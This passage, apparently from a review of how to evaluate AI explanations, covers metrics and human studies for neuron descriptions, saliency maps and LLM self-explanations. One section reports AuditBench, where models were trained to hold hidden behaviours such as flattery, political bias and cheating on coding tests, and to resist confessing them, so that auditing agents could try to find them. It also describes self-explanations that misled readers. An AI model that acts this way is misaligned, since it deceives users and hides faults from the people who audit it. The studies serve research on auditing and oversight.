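| Recall | 0.67 | Failed extra labels |
| Spearman's rho | 0.09 | Failed both |

Pearson's r is the best default on this evidence. Cosine similarity did almost as well, but unlike r, it changes if every activation rises by the same amount. Precision did almost as well as F1 even though it failed a test, so the two kinds of evidence agree only roughly.

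The class names are an imperfect reference. For example, the neuron for huskies may have learned to fire on snow, and the description "snow" would then count as wrong. This should be uncommon in an accurate classifier, and it would affect all the metrics, so it probably doesn't explain the large gaps between them.

### Scoring only the strongest activations

Even a good metric can fail if the evaluator picks the wrong inputs. OpenAI's method calculated its correlation on the inputs with the highest activations plus some random ones, because random inputs alone can miss what a neuron responds to. A random sample of 50 pictures, for example, has a 60% chance of containing no dogs, and would then show nothing about when the dog neuron fires.

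But suppose the sample has 25 dogs and 25 random pictures, two of which show other animals. The correlation for "animals" then rises from 0.30 to 0.92. If five of the dogs are poodles, the correlation for "poodles" falls from 0.45 to 0.33. The worse description now scores much higher, because half the pictures show dogs and only two show animals that don't fire the neuron.

Oikarinen and colleagues found the same problem with real neurons. In the extra-labels test, the correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons with ordinary sampling but for only 60% with OpenAI's sampling. On the neurons with known functions, OpenAI's sampling lowered the result for Pearson's r from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below the result for recall. They think this sampling also explains why an earlier study found low F1 scores for descriptions that OpenAI's method had rated very highly.

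An evaluator can keep the extra dog pictures and correct for them afterwards. Dogs make up half the sample but only 1% of all the pictures, so each dog picture should count for much less. With this weighting, the correlation for "animals" falls from 0.92 to about 0.32, close to the true value.

### Human raters for $720

This correction, known as importance sampling, made it affordable to have people test descriptions against pictures from across the whole range of activations. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions. Having three people check one description against every picture in the dataset would have cost about $600. Instead, two people checked each description against 90 pictures, at a cost of 72 cents per pair and $720 in total.

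The researchers chose the 90 pictures using SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image. They were more likely to select a picture if both its activation and SigLIP's estimate were unusual, because such pictures affect the correlation most. They then weighted each picture to correct for the uneven selection. This method needed about 30 times fewer pictures than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

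Rater mistakes were the other problem. On five neurons with clear descriptions, such as "lizard", online workers gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. An error rate that high would badly distort the score for a rare concept. One person judging all 10,000 pictures in the dog example would correctly mark about 87 dogs but also mark 1,287 other pictures by mistake. The correlation for "dogs" would then be only 0.21, even though the description is perfect.

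The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to appear. If only 1% of pictures show a dog and two raters both report one, the chance that they are right is 31%. With a prior estimate of 50% from SigLIP, that chance rises to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates as the prior reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

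The calculation assumes that raters make random mistakes at the same rate on every description. They probably make more mistakes when asked to recognise an obscure breed of dog than a lizard, and two raters may well make the same mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts might favour simple descriptions for this reason.

The study compared five methods of describing 100 neurons in each of two image models, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use large language models to write descriptions. CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Linear Explanations choose from a list of concepts. SigLIP had already scored the same methods automatically. The human scores below use the same 1% prior for every picture, so SigLIP influenced only which pictures people saw.

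| Method | ResNet-50, automatic | ResNet-50, human | Transformer, automatic | Transformer, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods remained stable and that SigLIP's scoring is reliable. For the transformer, the five methods keep the same order (two-sided p = 0.017). For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth to second (tau = 0.6, p = 0.23). When SigLIP's estimates also enter the human scores, only one neighbouring pair changes places. A comparison of five methods can show that the automatic score picked the same winner as people did, but not that it would rank a new method correctly.

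The two sets of scores are not fully independent either, because SigLIP scored the methods, helped choose the pictures, and supplied the labels from which Linear Explanations learned its descriptions. When the human scores left out SigLIP's estimates, Linear Explanations still came first, but it led the runner-up by only about 1.2 standard errors on each model. That calculation treats the methods' scores as independent. Comparing the methods neuron by neuron would be more precise and might show a clearer lead.

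All the scores are low. The best correlation in the table, 0.30, is the same as the score "animals" gets for the dog neuron. One reason is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short phrase can cover. Descriptions that combine several concepts with different weights, such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat", reached 0.35 on the transformer in automatic scoring, but they are harder to read. Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest that the language-model methods did poorly because they look only at the strongest activations and so write descriptions that are too specific.

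### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Language models can also describe their own behaviour by explaining an answer they have just given. An evaluator can test such an explanation in a similar way, by checking whether a reader can use it to predict what the model does next. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model then says that they cannot, its explanation has misled the reader.

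The example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which ran this test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models answered yes-or-no questions that required some background knowledge, and explained their answers. The same models then wrote follow-up questions, and human raters judged what answer, if any, each explanation implied.

When an explanation implied an answer, GPT-3.5 gave that answer 77% of the time and GPT-4 gave it 81% to 84% of the time. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and the figure dropped from 83% to 38%. But nobody made predictions without an explanation, and a reader who knew the right answers might have predicted many of the model's answers from that alone.

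Later studies added that comparison. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most came from real data, such as the records of two heart patients who differed in no more than two respects. Five other language models saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

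(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the result is 6/20, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the results ranged from 11% to 37%.

An explanation can improve predictions by providing general knowledge about the task, without revealing anything about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested for this by swapping in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger, so the original explanations contained something specific to the model.

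The part of an explanation's benefit that is specific to the model being explained may be small. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had small language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They then had a larger model, GPT-5 mini, predict the small models' answers to a second question about the same passage. Seeing a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points for that model and by an average of 18.2 points for two other models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore had little to do with which model was being explained.

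The choice of follow-up questions can also favour one kind of explanation. In that study, step-by-step reasoning improved predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer improved them by only 3 to 4. Chen and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two kinds. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped more because reasoning about a passage can give away the answer to another question about it. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the reasoning includes the observation that the passage contains nothing about an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question is when that office was founded.

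Most of these tests use language models as the readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people, using GPT-4's explanations of 50 answers and seven follow-up questions for each answer. The explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models. The weaker of two language models gained about 31 percentage points and the stronger about 15, because the stronger model already predicted more answers correctly without the explanations.

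Some of that gain may come from the weaker model guessing more often when it has an explanation. Without one, it was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of yes-or-no question, which is worse than chance. It could decline to answer, and the researchers apparently counted that as a wrong prediction.

The benefit also disappeared in a less controlled setting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave five language models transcripts of another model's behaviour and asked them to predict what it would do if the input changed. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the predictions. Explanations produced after training designed to improve them helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The paper suggests that the difference in tasks may explain why its results conflict with those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Anyone relying on a model's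 explanations should therefore test them on the kind of task the model will do, with readers about as capable as the intended ones.

### Whether convincing explanations predict better

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning how factually correct and logical it was. For each question, they compared four explanations from two models, each prompted in two ways, and correlated the plausibility ratings with how well each explanation predicted later answers. The average correlation was 0.01 with Pearson's r and 0.02 with Spearman's rho.

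In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork. The explanation is sensible and factually correct. But when the researchers asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered no.

Noisy measurements can hide a relationship, and the plausibility ratings were fairly noisy, with a correlation of only 0.39 between two raters' scores. The prediction scores were probably noisy too, since each was based on a handful of follow-up questions, but Chen and colleagues don't report how reliable they were. Even if their reliability was as low as 0.1, a true correlation of 0.5 would have appeared as 0.5 × √(0.39 × 0.1), or about 0.10. A strong relationship is therefore unlikely, although a weak one is possible.

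Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also produce explanations that sound reasonable but mislead. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, all five predictors were wrong after reading an explanation in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

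Better writing doesn't seem to help either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth used an attribution method to find the sentence in a passage that most influenced an answer. Inserting that sentence into a fixed template improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o mini turned the method's results into more fluent prose, predictions improved by only about 2 points. The rewriting may have removed useful details, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that fluency itself is useless. In *Would this change your answer?*, the trained models' explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, which is probably why they misled the stronger predictors. Neither result includes ratings of how convincing people found the explanations, so Chen and colleagues' correlation remains the most direct evidence.

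### Models with a hidden behaviour

A planted behaviour can serve as a reference for a written description of a whole model, as a planted watermark does for a saliency map. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and combined each with two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which produced 56 models. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, so the reference described something the models did.

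An agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to identify the behaviour. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It wrote down ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
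| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The measure resembles recall, because the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. A list of common faults, such as flattery and self-promotion, would sometimes succeed by luck. Running the agent on the original Llama and counting how often its guesses matched one of the 14 behaviours would show how much luck contributes. Luck affects the comparison between tools less, since the agent had ten guesses with each tool.

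Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model saw only the tool's output and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a language model that knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

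When the agent had to write its own prompts for text completion, it didn't try the tool at all in two thirds of runs. The automated version reliably revealed behaviours that the agent found in only about 15% of runs. Other tools also distracted the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

The agent could also fail to understand good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A tool that labels patterns in a model's activations found a pattern related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. With a model hostile to AI regulation, the same tool found patterns related to regulation, and the agent's success rose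 from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. A judge who already knows the behaviour can recognise a clue in both cases, but an investigator has to think of the behaviour first. A tool's own score can therefore overestimate how much it will help.

The results also depend on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviour. On the models hardest to investigate, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Part of the reason may be that Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 of the models with the weaker training against confessing. Real faults might be easier or harder to find than implanted ones. The original Llama also has its own quirks, and an agent that correctly described one of them would still have failed.

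People might use the tools better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. But once people know the answer for a model, they can't fairly test another tool on it, so comparing 13 set-ups on 56 models would take a very large number of auditors.

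## When the two kinds of evidence disagree

The lender's table of contributions may match the loan model exactly without helping applicants say what would get them a loan. Applicants may also do well with an explanation that matches the model poorly. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different things, but the lender needs to know why the results differ before it can decide what to put in its letter.

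The two kinds of evidence sometimes agree. In the study where people checked descriptions of neurons against pictures, the method that did best with the raters also got the best automatic scores. But those raters judged whether a phrase fits a picture, which is also what the automatic score estimates. Seven other studies compared automatic scores with people's performance or opinions, and none found a score that could replace asking people.

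### Scores that use a reference

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether heatmaps that fit the object better are also more useful. They recruited 320 lay people online and showed each of them 30 photographs, with the label an image classifier had chosen and its confidence in that label. Participants had to say whether each label was right. About half the participants saw everyday photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and the rest saw photographs of dog breeds. Some also saw a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier confident.

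The reference was a box people drew around the object. The researchers scored each heatmap against the box in three ways and correlated the scores with participants' accuracy on the same photograph. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, Pearson's r was 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game, and 0.15 for a yes-or-no score that requires an overlap above 0.5. The other nine correlations, for Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet and both methods on the dog photographs, were between −0.12 and 0.07.

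These correlations cover only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, because the boxes belong to the correct label. The right answer was therefore always yes, and accuracy was how often people accepted the label. So people were hardly more willing to accept a correct label when the heatmap fitted the object. These correlations can't show whether a better-fitting heatmap would help people catch a wrong label.

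A box or outline gives a dog's ear and flank equal weight, although people don't consider them equally important. For *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (2021), Mohseni, Block and Ragan built a more detailed reference by having ten people circle the parts of each image that best represent the object, then combining their answers. For animals, the ten tended to circle the face. Another 200 people rated Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 pictures of cats and dogs on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ratings correlated more strongly with how well a heatmap matched the circled parts (0.43) than with how well it matched the animal's outline (0.27).

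The circled parts fit the ratings significantly better if both correlations cover all 100 pictures (Williams test, t = 4.0). The published p-values leave some doubt that they do, because the larger correlation has the larger p-value, which is impossible with the same number of pictures. Either way, the result shows that two groups of people moderately agree about which parts of a cat matter. Mohseni and colleagues say they don't intend their reference to measure faithfulness to the model.

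For text, the usual reference is a set of sentences that people have marked. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied systems that use Wikipedia to answer a question and list the sentences that support the answer. For example, a system asked for the size of the desert around the town of Ghanzi should list the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and the one that gives the Kalahari's area. The public HotpotQA leaderboard ranks these systems by a score that combines the correctness of the answer with the overlap between the listed and marked sentences.

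Schuff and colleagues took ten systems from the leaderboard and added five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. They recruited 75 people, five for each system, who each rated 25 answers and explanations. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5, which they call weak. However, they used Kendall's tau. For normally distributed data, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson's r of about 0.71, so some of the relationships may be stronger than they appear.

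Their better evidence comes from factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together. The automatic scores for answers were in the same group as people's judgments of whether the answer was correct, but the scores for supporting sentences shared a group with no human rating. The same people provided the ratings for both comparisons, so careless rating is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

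The leaderboard's main score also matched the ratings less closely for newer systems. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. That is plausible, but the study included only ten real systems, so each 12-month period contained just a few. The newer systems may also have been too similar in quality to rank.

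### Scores that don't use a reference

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, tested how well people and a neural network could recognise emotions in partly hidden faces. They took ten photographs of happy or angry faces and hid everything except the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, increasing the visible share from 5% to 60% in steps. At each step, 62 people named the emotion or said they didn't know. The researchers also computed a perturbation metric by feeding the masked faces to a network that recognises emotions and recording how well it did.

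People did best with the pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation, a method whose maps mostly show edges, and worst with those chosen by plain gradients. The network's results did not clearly rank the three methods. But Biessmann and Refiano were comparing human scores averaged over 62 people with metric scores that each came from a single prediction. Running the network on thousands of faces would have taken little computation and might have produced a stable ranking.

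A bigger problem with the human task is that participants named the emotion in the face instead of predicting the network's answer. Edges make a face easy to recognise whether or not the network relies on them, so the test may have measured how clearly each method's explanations show a face.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did ask people to predict a classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 people online and trained them on images, the classifier's predictions and saliency maps. Participants then predicted its output for new images without any maps. The usefulness score is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without maps, combined over three sessions, so 1.00 means the maps didn't help.

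| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Confusing ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Map made from the image alone | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Of the six attribution methods tested, Grad-CAM was the most useful for huskies and wolves and the least useful for the ImageNet pictures. No metric that gives each method one fixed score could match both results. Colin and colleagues report that none of their faithfulness metrics predicted when a method would help. The complexity of an attribution map and the difficulty of telling which feature it points to were better predictors of failure.

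In the counterfactual study by Liedeker and colleagues, only the trust score, one of seven metrics, correlated significantly with the combined rating across all 85 counterfactuals (r = 0.31, interval about 0.10 to 0.49). The trust score is high when the altered case lies much closer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

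The overall figures combine datasets with opposite patterns. For mushrooms, the metrics for the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings, with significant correlations between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and several reached 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes in the mushroom data and more comprehensive ones in the obesity data.

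That conclusion may be backwards. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), so a low number is a good rating. The paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. If the researchers didn't reverse it, people preferred larger changes to the mushrooms and gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with high trust scores. The patterns for mushrooms and obesity would still be opposite, but anyone using these metrics needs to know whether higher or lower scores go with better ratings.

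The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of the seven metrics, but most predictions were worse than guessing the average rating. They take this as a sign that the metrics don't capture what people care about. This is weak evidence, however, because each prediction model was fitted to only 20 to 24 counterfactuals, and a model with up to seven inputs can easily overfit so few cases.

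### One study, three kinds of evidence

Kares and colleagues compared three saliency methods on ratings, performance and seven automatic metrics. Their participants were technology graduates, about half of whom had some experience with saliency maps, so lay people might do worse. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one class, such as a breed of dog, with their saliency maps. They estimated what percentage of that class the classifier gets right, then predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

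| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Automatic metrics on which it was best | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM produced significantly better accuracy estimates than the other two methods, although its advantage over Guided Backpropagation was only 2.2 points. Satisfaction did not differ significantly, but the study had too little power to rule out modest differences. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, including the only one that used a reference. That metric measured the share of heat inside a box around the object, which was 44% for Guided Backpropagation and 39% for Grad-CAM.

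Counting wins is a crude way to combine metrics, and these metrics gave conflicting rankings. Guided Backpropagation was best on deletion, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. It was worst on insertion, which adds those pixels to a blurred image and records how far confidence rises. Someone who had chosen insertion in advance would have found that Grad-CAM scored best and that users favoured it too. With only three methods, agreement or disagreement between a metric and users is weak evidence.

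Kares and colleagues may also have interpreted one of the metrics backwards. They used two measures of how concise a map is, entropy and sparseness, and treated low values of both as good. Under that reading, the two measures rank the maps in exactly opposite orders. If high sparseness means a concise map, as the name suggests, the orders match and Guided Backpropagation scores best on five metrics. It would also make sense that higher sparseness went with better estimates in two results that the researchers call unexpected.

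They then tested whether, within each method, people made better estimates for classes where the maps scored well. Of 21 such associations, 12 were significant, but several were in the wrong direction. For example, people made worse estimates for classes where LIME maps had better insertion scores. The box-based metric was among the most consistent. Better scores on it were associated with better estimates for two of the three methods, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found near-zero correlations.

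These associations are less certain than they look. Everyone in a group saw the same 12 classes, so each metric had only 12 values per method, however many people answered. The analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes, even though some classes are easier to estimate than others. Someone who guesses 75% every time will be 5 points off for a class with 80% accuracy and 35 points off for one with 40%, whatever the saliency maps show. A metric that happens to be high for the first class and low for the second will seem to predict how useful a map is.

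### Ground truth and user performance together

None of these seven studies scored explanations against a ground truth. The reference boxes, circled parts and marked sentences all came from people, and the other metrics used no reference. The studies therefore can't show whether explanations known to be more accurate help people more.

Some other experiments come closer. In the apartment study and in *AuditBench*, accurate information about a model didn't always help, although the investigator in *AuditBench* was an AI agent. Colin and colleagues also describe a study with artificial images whose creators knew which features biased the classifier. Participants tried to identify those features, but neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations helped them. The study used the known features to mark people's answers, not to score the explanations.

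Combining the two kinds of evidence would be fairly simple. A researcher could train a classifier that has to rely on a watermark, as Zhou and colleagues did, and generate heatmaps that place from 0% to 100% of their heat on it. People who don't know about the watermark would study some of these heatmaps and then predict the classifier's output for new images. If their accuracy rose with the share of heat on the watermark, that share would be a useful guide to how well a heatmap helps people with this task. If it didn't, an incorrect reference could not be the reason, because the classifier has to rely on the watermark.

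### Checking for noise

Noise is the easiest cause to check because the lender already has the data. The lender can randomly split the raters into two halves, average each half's ratings of every explanation, and correlate the two sets of averages. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of the full averages is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). For example, halves that correlate at 0.25 give a reliability of 0.40, which is low enough to make a real relationship look much weaker than it is.

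In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, only about two people saw each photograph with a given heatmap. With Grad-CAM, people accepted 89% of the correct ImageNet labels. If the true acceptance rate varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of two answers has a reliability of about 0.38, and the observed correlation of 0.22 corresponds to a true one of about 0.36. The largest of the nine other correlations is only 0.07, but its 95% interval reaches 0.23, which the same correction raises to 0.4 or 0.5. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong link between box scores and acceptance, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

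The automatic score can also be noisy, as the single predictions in the emotion study show, and calculating it on more inputs remedies this. Testing explanations that differ little in quality has a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues dropped three attribution methods after a pilot because the heatmaps looked too noisy to help anyone. This was sensible on a limited budget, but it removed the explanations that people would probably have found least useful.

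If the data are reliable and cover a wide range of explanations, and the interval still excludes any useful correlation, the disagreement is probably real and has another cause.

### When the reference describes the object

In the experiment with huskies and wolves, the classifier relied on the background, such as snow, and mostly ignored the animal. Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy from 66% to 86% in the second session. Nobody in that study scored the heatmaps against a box around the animal, but a heatmap on the snow would score badly, so the explanations that taught people most about the classifier would be rated the worst.

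An evaluator can test whether this has happened by changing the image and checking the classifier's label. If the label usually stays the same when the same object appears on a different background, and changes when a different object appears on the same background, the box is a reasonable guide to what the classifier uses. If not, the evaluator should set those images aside and recalculate the correlation. For the loan model, the evaluator would alter the facts that credit officers marked as important and check that the score changes.

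A bounding box can be a misleading reference explanation if the classifier uses only part of the object, like the corners of a square. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people were often right even when the heatmap barely overlapped the box.

### When people answer from the input alone

No faithfulness score can predict people's accuracy if they ignore the part of the explanation that is about the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by giving one group heatmaps from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a picture and knows nothing about the classifier. These are the average accuracies, over photographs that included wrong labels:

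| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM was half a point better than a heatmap with no information about the classifier, and neither was clearly better than no explanation. With just over 30 people per group, the interval for the difference between the two heatmaps runs from about −3 to 4 points, so a small benefit is possible. But the simplest interpretation is that people looked at the photograph and decided for themselves whether it showed, for example, a lorikeet. Dog breeds were harder to judge this way, and people's accuracy on them was much lower.

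The averages also don't show how each heatmap affected people's decisions. On ordinary photographs of dogs, people with Grad-CAM accepted 78% of the correct labels and 61% of the wrong ones, compared with 71% and 54% for the heatmap that didn't depend on the classifier. Grad-CAM made people about 7 points more likely to agree with the classifier whether it was right or wrong, so it didn't help them tell correct labels from wrong ones.

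Kares and colleagues didn't include a control group that saw no maps or one that saw maps unrelated to the classifier, so it is unclear whether any of their three maps helped. If the real explanation does no better than such controls, the next step is to change the task so that common sense isn't enough, as in the loan study. An evaluator using photographs could choose ones that the classifier mislabels for a consistent reason and ask people to predict its label.

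### When people can't read the explanation

An explanation can contain the right information in a form that people can't use. The best way to check for this is to ask participants about the explanation before asking them about the model. In the loan study, they could be asked which fact in the table of contributions lowered the score most. If only 40% answer "debt", the table is hard to read. If 90% do but still can't predict what would change if the applicant's debt were average, they understand the table but need something else, perhaps a reminder that the lender requires a score of 0.50.

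Another check is to show one group the table and another group the same information in a sentence, such as "your debt lowered your score by 0.30, more than anything else". Both are equally faithful, so any difference in performance must come from the presentation.

Comparisons of attribution methods often change the method and the presentation together. Kares and colleagues laid Grad-CAM's maps over a clearly visible photograph and LIME's over a faint one, and showed Guided Backpropagation's with no photograph behind them. All groups also saw the original photograph above the map, but the LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups had to match the two by eye, which could account for some of Grad-CAM's advantage. Showing every map over the same photograph would reveal whether it did.

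Sometimes an explanation lacks the information people need, so changing its format won't help. This probably happened with the ImageNet pictures that Colin and colleagues used. If people can describe the map accurately and several formats make no difference, the next step is to try another kind of explanation, such as showing similar examples.

### When ratings record appeal

People who rate an explanation usually can't see the model, so they judge by what they can see. Mohseni and colleagues asked participants how good the AI was at "explaining" the object in the picture, which encourages people to check whether the heatmap covers the object. Participants rated heatmaps that missed part of the animal lower than ones that extended into the background. That preference would be wrong for a classifier that relies on the background.

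An explanation's appearance also affects how people rate it. In a second round with the same pictures, LIME's blocky heatmaps got lower ratings than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the difference wasn't fully explained by how well the heatmaps matched the circled parts. People may also prefer one explanation but do better with another. Schuff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants trusted one of two decision aids more and found it more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other.

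To check what the ratings measure, a researcher can secretly replace some explanations with ones made for a different model or for a network with random weights. If the ratings stay the same, they can't depend on whether the explanation fits the model. They may still show which letter applicants prefer, and the lender should report them as a measure of preference. The researcher can also compare each person's ratings with that person's performance.

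A drop in ratings after the swap doesn't prove that the original explanations are faithful either. Users may give a random network's heatmaps lower ratings because they are uglier, so the replacement should look as much like the original as possible. This is easy for a loan decision, because the lender can keep the table's layout and fill it with contributions from another model that made the same decision.

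### What each combination supports

An evaluator who has ruled out noise can interpret the two results together. The table applies when the automatic score measures agreement with a ground truth and participants had to predict the model's output. "High" performance means that participants who saw the explanation did better than both people who saw none and people who saw one that doesn't depend on the model. If the reference came from human annotations instead, none of these results would support a claim about faithfulness.

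| Match with ground truth | User performance | What one can claim | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The explanation describes what this model uses, and people like these participants can use it for this task. | Repeat both tests with the model and the readers for whom the explanation is meant. |
| High | Low | The explanation is right about the model but didn't measurably help these people. | See whether the interval rules out a useful benefit, then ask people what the explanation shows and try another format. |
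| Low | High | The explanation helped people predict the model in these cases, although it disagrees with the reference. | Confirm that the reference uses the right measure of importance and baseline, then test people on cases where the model departs from common sense. |
| Low | Low | Neither test supports using this explanation. | Run a known correct explanation and a random one through both tests to confirm that the tests can tell them apart. |
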